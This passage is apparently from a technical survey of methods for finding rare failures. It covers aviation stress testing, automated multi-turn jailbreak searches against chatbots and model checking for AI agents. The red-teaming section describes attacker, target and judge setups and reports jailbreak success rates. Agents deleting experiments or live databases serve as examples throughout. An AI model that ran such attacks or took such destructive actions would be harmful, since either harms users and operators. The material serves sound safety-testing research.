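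They used the method on a system in which people connected devices to a laptop, and found errors that the order of two events alone couldn't explain. But half of the 12 tests in the original array were impossible because they ran a scan before opening the application that performs it, so the testers had to rearrange them by hand. This problem would be worse with agents, since many of their actions depend on earlier ones. The arrays also include each event exactly once, while an agent may run the same command dozens of times. Kuhn (2023) extends the approach to the order in which combinations of input values occur.

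### Would agent failures follow the same pattern?

Some agent failures seem to need only a few conditions. The agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment because the disk was full and the experiment was in the largest directory it could find. But counts from conventional software can't show how typical this is, because a condition there is usually a setting or an input value, while a language model can respond to any detail of its context. For example, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer depended heavily on how Angell and colleagues worded the request. If a failure depends on many small features of the wording, a tester may not be able to reduce it to a short list of conditions.

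To count the conditions a failure needs, testers could restart a failed run from a point shortly before the harmful act, remove one suspected condition, and repeat the ending several times. They would leave the condition out if the failure still occurred and put it back if the failure stopped, then test the next condition in the same way. At the end they would have a small set of conditions that are all needed for the failure.

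Suppose there are ten suspected conditions and the failure recurs in half of the repeats. If the failure never recurs in ten repeats with one condition removed, that condition almost certainly matters. Testing all ten conditions takes about 100 repeats, which at $10 per repeat costs $1,000 for each failed run analyzed. If the failure recurs only once in a hundred repeats, each condition needs about 300 repeats, and the cost rises to $30,000.

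Collecting the failed runs is the harder part, since plain sampling costs $20 million for each failure as rare as the one-in-a-million deletion. Testers would have to start with more common failures, which may need fewer conditions. They could check whether the number of conditions rises as failures get rarer by comparing failures that occur once in ten, once in a hundred and once in a thousand runs. If it does, an array that covers only three conditions at a time could find most of the common failures and still miss the deletion.

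## How do aviation and driving tests search for sequences that end in failure?

Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars can often tell when a failure is near, because a simulator can measure how close two vehicles came. They use this measurement to guide their search for failures. Usually they leave the tested system unchanged and vary the *disturbances* it faces, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or another driver's swerve. Corso and colleagues define *falsification* as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate a stated requirement.

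### Turning a rule into a score

The requirement has to be precise enough for a computer to check. One such rule is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Aviation engineers call a violation a *near mid-air collision*.

A simulator can report the margin as well as whether a violation happened. The aircraft are safe at any moment if either distance is large enough, so the margin at that moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). The margin for the whole flight is the smallest of these values. At 600 feet horizontally and 120 vertically, the aircraft exceed the limits by 100 and 20 feet, so the margin is 100 feet. At 510 and 105 feet, it is 10 feet. At 450 and 60 feet, it is −40 feet, and the aircraft have broken the rule. Researchers call this kind of score *robustness*.

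With a graded score, a search can keep changing the disturbances in whatever direction shrinks the margin. But it can get stuck if every small change raises the margin, even when a very different sequence would cause a failure. *Simulated annealing*, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues review, escapes by sometimes accepting a change that raises the margin. It accepts an increase of Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes it accept fewer of these changes. Methods like this adjust a whole sequence at once, so they work poorly on long runs, where the number of possible sequences is enormous. Other methods build the sequence step by step and reuse the parts that worked.

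### Looking for the most likely failure

Some failures tell an engineer very little. An oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car at the last second, and no software could prevent the crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. (The first author is Ritchie Lee of NASA, not the Lee who studied agents' unusual tool calls.)

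Their method uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Here the program's choices are the disturbances. At each step it picks one, the simulator moves forward with the tested system reacting as it normally would, and the program receives a reward:

- At every step before the end, the reward is log p, where p is the probability of that disturbance in ordinary conditions.
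- If the run ends in a failure, the reward is a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, the reward is −d, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the step rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose one near collision needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001. Their step rewards total about −4.6 and −6.9, so the first scores higher, and it is ten times as likely. A flight in which the aircraft never come closer than 800 feet loses 800 points, far more than either near collision. The program therefore learns first to cause a failure, and then to cause it in more likely ways.

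For aircraft, the miss distance was the straight-line distance at the closest point. This doesn't match the rule exactly. An aircraft 150 feet directly above another hasn't broken the rule, while a pair 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically has, although they are three times as far apart. The measure is still a useful guide because both flights are far more dangerous than one with a mile between the aircraft. A tester without such a measure can give every harmless run the same large penalty, but the search then has no information about which runs came closer to failure until it finds its first one. The six-choice deletion has the same problem because it only shows at the end.

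### How the tree search chooses

Lee and colleagues optimised the reward with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which records the disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. Each simulated flight goes through four stages. In *selection*, the search starts at the root and, at every fork it already knows, follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the average reward earlier flights earned after taking this branch, n is the number of those flights, N is the number of flights that have reached the fork, and c sets how much the search explores. When the flight reaches a point that isn't in the tree, the search adds it (*expansion*). The search then finishes the flight with random disturbances (*rollout*) and uses the resulting reward to correct the averages along the flight's path (*update*).

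The second term in the formula gives a larger bonus to branches with fewer tries. Suppose 100 flights have reached a fork with two branches, whose averages are −300 and −400, and c is 100, as in the aircraft tests. If the worse branch has had only two tries, its bonus is 152 and the other's is 22, so the next flight takes the worse branch. If it has had ten tries with the same average, its bonus is only 68, and the next flight takes the better branch.

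A pilot's turn can take countless values, so the search also needs a rule for when to try a new one. In the aircraft tests, a fork visited N times could have at most about 0.5 × N^0.85 branches, which is 25 after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000. Without such a limit, the search would try a new value on every visit and never repeat one often enough to show whether it was good.

### Random seeds as choices

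Lee and colleagues tested collision-avoidance software that came as a compiled program. They couldn't read or set its internal state, so they couldn't save a flight partway through and resume from there.

They got around this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. Its numbers look random but depend entirely on a starting value, the *seed*. The search picks a seed at each step, and the simulator uses it to draw that step's disturbance. If the seeds are picked at random, disturbances occur with their ordinary probabilities. Reusing the same seeds reproduces the flight exactly, so the search can return to an earlier point by replaying the seeds from the beginning. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a practical reason for the same choice: the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models are too complicated to control one by one.

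Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can identify a seed that worked but can't try a slightly sharper version of the same turn. Replaying from seeds also means simulating the first part of the flight again, so unlike splitting from a saved state, it saves no computation on each run. All the benefit comes from choosing better runs.

### The ACAS X tests

ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes while the US aviation regulator was developing the system to replace an older one, TCAS. The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when they were not following an instruction. Each flight lasted up to 50 steps.

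They also compared the two systems by having the search control two simulators at once, one running each system, with the same seeds. The search received a reward when it made one system fail while the other kept the aircraft apart.

| Test | Starting situations | Simulated flights for each | Situations with a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
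| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

In a separate test on 100 two-aircraft situations, Lee and colleagues gave plain sampling the same computing time as the tree search. Plain sampling found no near collisions at any time limit they tried, while the tree search found more as the limit rose.

That comparison may make the search look slightly better than it is. Other researchers had simulated about six million two-aircraft encounters with a later ACAS X prototype, and near collisions occurred in about one in 5,700. Plain sampling can find failures that common. If most of the risk comes from a small share of starting situations, repeating the same 100 situations may miss nearly all of it, just as repeatedly testing an AI agent on a few tasks can miss the dangerous one. Drawing a new situation for every flight might have improved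 plain sampling's results, but it wouldn't have shown how a particular encounter can go wrong.

The most useful discovery came from the three-aircraft test. Aircraft with ACAS X coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the system gave them the same vertical rate to follow, which left them converging at similar heights. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but the search had no information about it. That the search still found the problem is decent evidence that the method can find real design faults.

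Many of the other failures happened only when several things went wrong together. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between an instruction and the pilot's response, so the pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft when the climb began.

### Why 18 in 100 is not a failure rate

The search picks disturbances to cause failures, so finding a near collision in 18 of 100 situations doesn't mean that 18% of such encounters end in one. For the same reason, the search correctly indicated that ACAS X was safer than TCAS but didn't measure how much safer. There were more than twice as many situations where only TCAS failed as where only ACAS X failed, while studies with plain sampling found that ACAS X reduced the risk by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

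Knowing the probability of the most likely failure wouldn't be enough to estimate the failure rate either. Suppose the most likely failing sequence has a probability of 10^-8, and a thousand others have a probability of 10^-9 each. The failure rate is then about one in a million, and the most likely sequence, which the search returns, accounts for about 1% of it. For continuous disturbances such as turn rates, Lee and colleagues can only report a probability density, which ranks sequences but isn't a probability.

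Tests of self-driving cars show how a search for dangerous situations could also be used to estimate a failure rate. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes work by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others, published in *Nature*. A real automated car drove on test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. The researchers had trained the virtual drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres that are rare on real roads.

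Most driving data is of little use for this training because nothing dangerous happens in it. The researchers removed the uneventful stretches and trained the virtual drivers only on the moments that mattered, such as another car running a red light. They call this *dense reinforcement learning*. *Sparse* rewards, which come too rarely for a program to learn much from them, are a common problem in driving research. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes a different remedy, a "risk field" that provides guidance throughout the drive.

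The university's headline says that the method cuts testing time and cost by a factor of a thousand, but the article says that it cuts the miles by 99.99%, or a factor of ten thousand. An automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death for comparison with human drivers. The first figure would reduce that to 275,000 miles and the second to 27,500.

To estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic from crashes among terrible drivers, a tester can use importance sampling again, this time altering the surroundings instead of the tested system. Recorded traffic can supply the original probabilities, since it shows how often drivers cut in or brake hard. As before, the estimate will usually be too low if the altered traffic rarely produces a kind of crash that happens in real traffic.

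### What these searches miss

Adaptive stress testing tends to return variations of one failure. Once it has found a near collision, it searches only for more likely versions of that collision, with no reward for finding a different kind. In the test where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't, Lee and colleagues kept the ten best sequences from each situation and found 28 near collisions, but these came from only ten situations. Corso and colleagues mention adding a reward for exploration. They also describe searching for a short rule that covers many failing sequences, which can be more informative to an engineer than 28 separate examples.

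Errors in the simulator can produce unrealistic failures or hide real ones. Some simulated near collisions occurred because a pilot suddenly steered towards the other aircraft. ACAS X makes this less likely by warning pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator left those warnings out. The simulated sensors also had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find collisions caused by a faulty sensor reading or a pilot who ignores the instruction.

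In the 82 two-aircraft situations where the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Proving that no failure exists requires formal methods, which Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues cover separately from falsification in *Algorithms for Validation*.

Without a proof, a tester can measure how much of the space the search has covered. One measure is *dispersion*, the size of the largest gap with no tested sequence in it. But dispersion is hard to compute when each sequence has many parts, and a failure can always lie inside a smaller gap. A tester can also measure coverage of the simulator's states, but many states may be impossible to reach, so coverage may never get close to 100%. For this case, Corso and colleagues describe a rule of ending the search when more runs no longer add much coverage. The search may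 still have missed a dangerous state.

### When the disturbances are sentences

For a language-model agent, the disturbances would include users' messages, the contents of files and the replies from tools. A tester can simulate all of these, but log p is missing because there is no agreed probability that a user will write a certain sentence.

A language model that plays the user is the obvious substitute, since it assigns a probability to every message it writes. But those probabilities depend on which model the tester picks and how they instruct it. They also fall as messages get longer. If each token has a probability of 0.2, a five-token message has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and a 20-token message about 1 in 100 trillion. A search that rewards likelihood would therefore favour short messages.

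The probability of a message's exact wording can also mislead the tester about how common the message is. If one user in ten makes a certain complaint, in a thousand equally common wordings, each wording has a probability of one in 10,000. A strange request that one user in a thousand makes, always in the same words, would look ten times as likely. The tester could avoid this by grouping messages by meaning and estimating from past conversations how often each kind occurs. The estimates get harder to make as a conversation goes on, because the probability should depend on everything said so far and few past conversations will match.

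Testers can also set the probabilities themselves. *Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) describes Neo, a system in which one agent writes questions, another evaluates the answers, and the tester adjusts the probabilities of different scenarios. Any failure rate from such a test depends on which users the tester imagined. In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) change ordinary multi-turn sessions to create a security risk, then judge the agent's complete record. The percentages they report apply to their 2,254 test cases, not to sessions in normal use.

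A tester who only wants to find a failure can drop the likelihood term and rule out implausible disturbances instead. Corso and colleagues cite a driving test that penalised simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws, and a tester could similarly exclude messages that no real user would send. The tester then can't tell from the search which failures matter most. A company may do better to start with disturbances whose frequency it can measure, such as expired logins, full disks and tool calls that time out.

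The miss distance needs a replacement too. For a rule like "Never delete the live database", there is no comparable measure of how close a run came to failure, so the tester would have to reward intermediate events such as obtaining elevated permissions or connecting to the live database. This brings back the earlier difficulty of knowing which events lead to the failure.

An agent can also respond differently to the same messages and tool replies, deleting a database in one run and not in the next. In the aircraft tests, by contrast, the same seeds always produced the same flight, so one failing sequence was enough to reproduce the failure. If a sequence of disturbances causes an agent to delete a database 1% of the time, six runs of that sequence have a 94% chance of producing no deletions, and the search would then move on. Reinforcement learning can in principle handle this randomness,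 but only by repeating runs. Even without extra repeats, using the two-aircraft test's budget of 2,000 runs for each starting task would cost $40,000 per task in the running example, or $4 million for 100 tasks.

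## How do automated conversation tests choose which branches to follow?

To test a chatbot automatically, red teamers often have a second language model, the *attacker*, play the user. The attacker receives a forbidden goal, such as obtaining instructions for a crime, and writes a message. The model under test, the *target*, replies, and a third model, the *judge*, scores how harmful the reply is. If the attacker writes several alternative messages at each turn, the conversations form a tree. Each node is the conversation up to that point, and each of its children adds one new attacker message and the target's reply.

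The aircraft tests used Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to low-scoring branches. Many conversation tests use a simpler method that continues only the highest-scoring conversations and permanently drops the rest.

### How much pruning saves

If the tester tries four new messages per conversation at each of five turns, the full tree has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 nodes, and each node requires a reply from the target. Keeping only the best three conversations after each turn reduces the total to at most 52 nodes, with four in the first turn and at most twelve in each later turn.

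Keeping a fixed number of nodes per turn is called beam pruning. Sharon (2026) compares it with two other rules in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, a study of how language models search for solutions to problems. Per-node pruning keeps the best few children of every node, and threshold pruning keeps every node that scores well enough.

| Rule | Nodes in 5 turns | Nodes in 10 turns | What it can discard |
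|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 1,364 | 1,398,100 | Nothing |
| Beam, best three per turn | 52 | 112 | A promising conversation, if three others score higher |
| Per node, best two children each | 124 | 4,092 | The third-best child of a strong conversation, even if it beats every child of a weak one |
| Threshold | 4 to 1,364 | 4 to 1,398,100 | Everything, if the judge's scores are all low |

Only beam search keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of turns. But the three branches it keeps may all descend from the same first message, so the search can end up exploring variations of one conversation. Per-node pruning keeps more variety, but the number of nodes still doubles every turn. With a threshold, the tester can't know in advance how much computation the search will need.

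In some puzzles, a program can prove that a branch is a dead end before discarding it. Sharon points out that this isn't possible for open-ended text, where pruning discards lower-ranked branches that might still have succeeded. Even the full tree of 1,364 nodes is only a sample of the possible conversations, since the attacker could have written other messages and the target could have answered the same messages differently.

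### Three tree searches

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Each node in its tree is a single message instead of a conversation. The attacker can see its earlier attempts, but the target receives each message without any history. In every round, the attacker writes several variations of each surviving message, and an evaluator model saves queries by discarding the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies and keeps the best messages for the next round.

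Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, ran this method for up to ten rounds, trying three variations of each message and keeping at most ten messages per round. With these settings, a search that starts from one message makes at most 249 queries, compared with 88,572 if it kept every message.

Tempest, which Zhou and Arel (2025), in *Tempest*, describe, searches over whole conversations. Its judge scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for a fully harmful answer. The search ranks conversations by their total score so far and drops those that stay at or near zero. It also passes information from one branch to the others. (An AI system called Zochi carried out the research and wrote the paper, and people checked the results.)

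*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree only to train the attacker, which holds a single conversation without branching in the actual tests. During training, the method, DialTree, discards malformed and off-topic messages, then randomly keeps up to 32 conversations per turn, regardless of their scores. With four children per node and five turns, the tree has at most 340 nodes. The attacker learns from whether each conversation eventually produced a harmful reply.

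The table compares each method with a version that doesn't branch. The settings for Tree of Attacks come from Morasso's study, and the success rates are the original ones.

| | Tree of Attacks | Tempest | DialTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 3 per message, 10 messages kept | Up to 5 | 4 per conversation, up to 32 kept |
| Depth | 10 rounds | 5 turns | 5 turns |
| Basis for pruning | Predicted success, then score of the reply | Total score of the replies | Format and topic, then chance |
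| Target in the comparison | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | Ten models |
| Success with branching | 84% | 97% | 77% |
| Success without branching | 48% | 41% | 69% |
| Average queries per goal | 29 (on GPT-4) | 48 | 2.8 (no tree during the test) |

The DialTree success rates come from a smaller version that trained with two branches. Comparing it with the unbranched attacker isolates the effect of the tree fairly well, because both had the same training goals and settings. The full version succeeded on 81.5% of goals on average across 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, although it had trained against only one small Llama model.

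The Tempest comparison is less clear. A single branch sends far fewer messages than five and can't use results from other branches, so several advantages contribute to the gap of 56 percentage points. The paper also defines success in two ways, and under one definition a conversation can succeed by accumulating enough mildly harmful replies without a fully harmful one.

### Is branching better than starting again?

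A tester limited to 50 queries could use them on a tree or on several separate conversations. Zhou and Arel compared Tempest with GOAT, which holds one conversation at a time. When they allowed GOAT ten attempts per goal, Tempest's advantage shrank to 9 percentage points on GPT-4 (97% against 88%) and 1 point on Llama 3.1 70B (92% against 91%).

The Tempest paper counts 60 queries for GOAT's ten attempts and 48 for Tempest on GPT-4, and concludes that Tempest is more efficient. But 60 appears to be GOAT's full allowance of ten attempts at six queries each, while Tempest's figure is an average per successful attack. GOAT succeeded on 46.6% of goals with one attempt, so a tester who stopped at the first success would use 6 queries on those goals and at most 60 on the rest, or no more than about 35 on average. On these figures, restarting the conversation, as GOAT does, uses fewer queries than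 Tempest's branching and finds slightly fewer failures.

Tree search did much worse in a stricter comparison. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed each method to generate 120 messages per goal. They tested four targets, the newest being DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and averaged the results over three ways of generating attacks.

| Target | One attempt | Tree of Attacks, 120 messages | 120 independent attempts |
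|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7% | 8.5% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 5.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 24.5% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% |

The budget counts messages written, so Tree of Attacks may have sent fewer of them to the target after pruning. That alone can't explain why it did no better than a single attempt on Llama 3 8B. One possibility is that the attackers, all based on a 7-billion-parameter model, couldn't make good use of the feedback. When Morasso and colleagues ran Tree of Attacks against gpt-oss-120b, its success rate ranged from 41% to 94% depending on which of five attackers it used, with averages of 30 to 69 queries. But one attacker with only 8 billion parameters succeeded 89% of the time, so size isn't the whole explanation.

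Independent attempts may also have an advantage because they are more varied. A search that keeps revising its best message can use much of its budget on near-copies. Guo and colleagues saw a related problem when training DialTree. Increasing the number of branches from one to four made the conversations more diverse, but with eight branches they became more alike again.

The main method in *Red-TTT* still uses the judge's scores, but to adjust the attacker's parameters between rounds rather than to choose which messages to revise. With the same 120 messages, it raised average success from 55.9% to 72.4%.

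Outside conversations, *JevAdvBench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a search's success comes just from trying more than once. It tested attacks that try to change a model's decisions. A single proposal succeeded 13.1% of the time, and the full search succeeded 43.2% of the time. The search had already reached 29.0% within 24 queries, or about one round, so more than half the gain over a single proposal came before it had gone much beyond its first set of candidates.

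### Openings that look harmless

Ranking conversations by how harmful they already are makes sense if the target's replies become harmful gradually, because a reply that contains part of a forbidden answer may well lead to the rest. But some failures begin with replies that contain nothing harmful, just as an agent that obtains elevated permissions does no damage until it uses them to delete something.

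Suppose a failure at the third turn requires one particular harmless-looking reply at each of the first two turns, while at least three other conversations score 1 or 2 out of 10. A beam of three drops the necessary conversation after the first turn, and would do so every time the test produced the same scores. If the tester kept three conversations at random, the necessary one would have a 3/4 chance of surviving the first turn and then a 3/12 chance of surviving the second, or about 19% overall.

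Guo and colleagues include two successful conversations that began with a reply in the safest category and reached the most harmful category at the fourth turn. A search that ranked conversations by score after the first turn might have dropped both. They hand-picked these examples, so the pair doesn't show how common this is. Across all of DialTree's test conversations, the share with a fully harmful reply rose from 26% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth. Later turns clearly matter, but the replies before a failure may already have looked partly harmful.

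The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method, don't settle the question. Mehrotra and colleagues found that removing pruning left the success rate within 12% of the full method's but nearly doubled the queries. Their goals were requests for forbidden information, which a target can partly satisfy, so even a clear benefit from pruning there might not apply to failures without warning signs. In DialTree, removing both the format and topic filters lowered success by 25 points on average, but neither filter uses harm scores. Zhou and Arel varied the number of branches in Tempest but not how it ranks them. A direct test would continue a random sample of low-scoring conversations to the end and count how many fail.

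A test can continue a conversation for several turns before scoring its opening, rather than judging the opening by its appearance. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which tests models that accept images as well as text, does this with Monte Carlo tree search. It bases the score on the last reply, so a harmless-looking opening can earn a high score if it leads to a failure soon afterwards. Each extra turn requires another query, and the method still misses failures that come after the last added turn.

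*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree search, RedTreez, that chooses branches using the results of earlier conversations. It records how often each branch has led to a harmful reply and credits each success to the earlier steps that led to it, so even a harmless-looking opening can build up a high success rate. The search removes branches whose success rate falls below a threshold, but can grow them again if the same kind of reply reappears.

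This works when failures are common. In tests, RedTreez succeeded in 66% of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one attacker and 58% with another. But a branch that leads to failure once in a hundred conversations has an 82% chance of showing no failures in its first 20 conversations, and would then look the same as a safe branch. For the one-in-a-million deletion, nearly every branch would show no failures.

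### Why search success is not a failure rate

Suppose one of the attacker's four possible messages gets a partly harmful reply, and one of the four possible follow-ups then gets a fully harmful one. If the attacker picked its messages at random, one conversation in 16 would fail this way. A search that tries all four messages at each turn and continues from the most harmful reply finds the failure every time, with eight queries, even though the target is no more likely to fail in any given conversation than before.

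The same difference appears in real tests. Morasso and colleagues also ran six tree searches in parallel for each goal, each with a different simulated user. Against gpt-oss-120b, the searches succeeded on 97% to 100% of goals, depending on the attacker, but only 3.7% to 8.0% of individual messages succeeded. If every message had an independent 5% chance of success, 90 messages would produce at least one success 99% of the time.

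If attempts are independent, a 50% success rate after 120 attempts could mean that each attempt has only about a one in 170 chance of success. It could also mean that attempts succeed easily on half the goals and never on the other half. Each attempt's chance of success is even harder to estimate when the search learns from earlier replies.

The judge's errors also accumulate over a search. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as failures, a search that collects 52 harmless replies has a 41% chance of reporting at least one false success. Horal and colleagues chose their judge for malicious code partly because it raised few false alarms, yet about 12% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Guo and colleagues trained their attacker with one judge and tested it with another, so that the attacker couldn't succeed just by exploiting the first judge's errors.

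Weights could correct part of the distortion, as they do in Weighted Ensemble, but only if the search keeps some low-scoring conversations. Beam search always drops them, so the estimate misses any failures they would have led to. Even a perfectly weighted estimate would describe only conversations with this particular attacker. If one real conversation in 10,000 pursued a forbidden goal and 5% of those succeeded, the rate in ordinary use would be five in a million conversations. That rate excludes harm that no user asked for, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake.

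Search success is more useful for comparing two versions of a model, but only if the attacker, goals, judge and query budget stay the same. Otherwise, success rates can differ widely even for the same model. Mehrotra and colleagues report that Tree of Attacks succeeded on 94% of goals against GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues, who used other goals and counted only replies in the most harmful category, found that it succeeded on 20%.

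## How did model checking cope with too many states, and what carries over?

A failure may exist even when a search finds none. *Model checking* can settle whether one exists for a system that engineers can describe completely. The engineer supplies a finite model of the system's possible states and the transitions between them, along with a property to check, such as "the agent never deletes the live database". The checker begins at the starting state, follows every transition and records each new state it reaches. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it returns the path that led there, called a *counterexample*. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds for every run of the model, however long.

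In *Model Checking*, Clarke and Lerda credit the method to Clarke and Emerson (1981) and, independently, Queille and Sifakis (1982). Engineers have since used it to find errors in computer hardware and communication protocols.

### From a tree of histories to a graph of states

With three options per step, a 200-step run has 2.7 × 10^95 possible trajectories. But suppose the agent's options at each step depend only on five yes/no facts: whether the disk is full, whether the agent has elevated permissions, whether its login has expired, whether it is connected to the live database, and whether it has deleted that database. These facts have 32 combinations, so a run is always in one of 32 states. With three options in each state, the checker follows at most 96 transitions.

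The checker can merge histories that reach the same state because what can happen next depends only on that state. An agent that fills the disk and then obtains permissions ends up in the same state as one that obtains permissions first, so the checker needs to examine what can follow only once.

Merging also makes the ideal progress score, the chance of eventual failure, easy to compute. If the tester knows the probability of each transition, they can work out each state's chance of a deletion with one call left, then with two, and so on. For 200 calls, this takes 19,200 multiplications and gives the exact failure rate without running the agent. Computer scientists call this *probabilistic model checking*. The model of clean, contaminated and failed runs was a small *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state.

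### Shrinking the search

Each component added to a system multiplies the number of possible states. Ten services with ten states each have 10^10 combinations, which a checker could examine in under three hours at a million per second. Twenty such services have 10^20 combinations, which would take more than three million years. In *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Clarke calls this the state explosion problem and says it is unavoidable in the worst case. But many real systems have regularities that a checker can exploit.

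Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, described whole sets of states at once instead of listing states one by one. They used *binary decision diagrams*, which are flow charts of yes/no questions in a fixed order. The diagram joins branches that would continue identically. For example, 68 switches have about 1.5 × 10^20 states in which an even number are on. Someone reading the switches in order only has to remember whether the number on so far is odd or even, so a diagram with 135 questions describes the whole set. The checker works on the diagram to find every state reachable in one more step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. This raised the number of states a checker could handle to 10^20, and later refinements raised it past 10^120.

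The limit is then the size of the diagram, which can depend heavily on the order of the questions. Suppose the set contains all pairs of equal 20-digit binary numbers. If the questions alternate between the two numbers, one digit at a time, the diagram needs only 60 nodes. If they go through the whole first number before starting the second, the diagram has to distinguish every possible first number and needs about 3.1 million nodes. For some sets, the diagram is large in every order.

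*Partial-order reduction* avoids checking every order of actions that don't affect each other. If ten programs each write one file in a separate folder, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 different states. The result is the same each time, so the checker can follow a single order, which has 11 states. The method doesn't reduce the number of states if the programs all edit the same file, or if the property being checked depends on the order.

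*Symmetry reduction* takes advantage of interchangeable components. If the ten services are identical, the checker only needs to track how many are in each state, which reduces 10^10 combinations to 92,378. If one of the ten has special permissions, the checker must track it separately, and the number rises to 486,200. If all ten differ, all 10^10 combinations remain.

*Abstraction* ignores details that may not matter. For example, an agent might be able to hold delete permissions only in a test environment, and lose them when it switches to the live one. A first abstraction might record only the environment, not the permissions. It then has to allow deletions in the live environment, because an agent with permissions could delete data there. The checker therefore finds a path in which the agent starts in the test environment, switches to the live one and deletes the database.

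*Counterexample-guided refinement* then checks whether the real system could follow that path, as *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) explains. Here it couldn't, because the switch revokes the permissions. The abstraction had raised a false alarm by treating live states with and without permissions as the same, so the checker separates them. It then finds that no run reaches the live environment with permissions, which completes the proof. The proof uses two yes/no facts, whatever else the system contains. In worse cases, the checker keeps adding details until the abstraction is as large as the original system.

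*Bounded model checking* looks only for failures within a fixed number of steps. For a system with 30 yes/no facts and a limit of 20 steps, the checker writes a logical formula with 630 variables, one for each fact at the start and after each step. The formula is true only if the values describe a legal run that ends in a failure. A *satisfiability solver* then searches for values that make the formula true. It doesn't have to try all 2^630 combinations, because it can rule out many at once. For example, if a deletion requires permissions and permissions require a request, the solver can rule out every run with a deletion but no request. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) counts bounded model checking among the major advances in the field. But solvers still fail on the hardest formulas, and a 20-step check can't find a failure that happens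 later.

### Statistical model checking

If a system has too many states even for these techniques, or nobody knows its transition rules, the tester can sample complete runs and check the property on each. This is *statistical model checking*. The number of states no longer matters, but the tester is back to the budgets of plain sampling. A standard formula gives the number of runs that put an estimate within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ:

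n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 185 runs. But an error of 0.1 is useless for rare failures, since an estimate of zero is within 0.1 of any failure rate up to 10%. For an error of one in ten million, the formula gives 184 trillion runs. That greatly overstates the number needed when failures are rare, because the formula has to hold for every possible failure rate. Estimating the rate of the one-in-a-million deletion with a relative error of 10% still takes the 100 million runs calculated earlier.

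### Why an agent's states rarely merge

An agent's state includes its context, which normally contains everything the agent has written and read so far. Two runs are in the same state only if their histories match word for word, and a run can't return to an earlier state while its context keeps growing. The graph of states is therefore still the original tree. The number of possible contexts is finite but far too large to enumerate. GPT-2, for example, accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^4,814 full-length contexts.

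The context also interferes with partial-order reduction. Two edits in separate folders leave the same files whichever comes first, but the context records the order, so the agent may behave differently afterwards. Decision diagrams and satisfiability solvers need transition rules written as manageable logical formulas, but a language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers learned in training.

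Refinement has a different problem because it depends on knowing whether a counterexample is real. For an ordinary program, the checker can determine this from the code. For an agent, the tester would have to run it and see whether it ever follows the counterexample's path. After a thousand runs, a path the agent takes once in a million runs will probably look the same as an impossible one.

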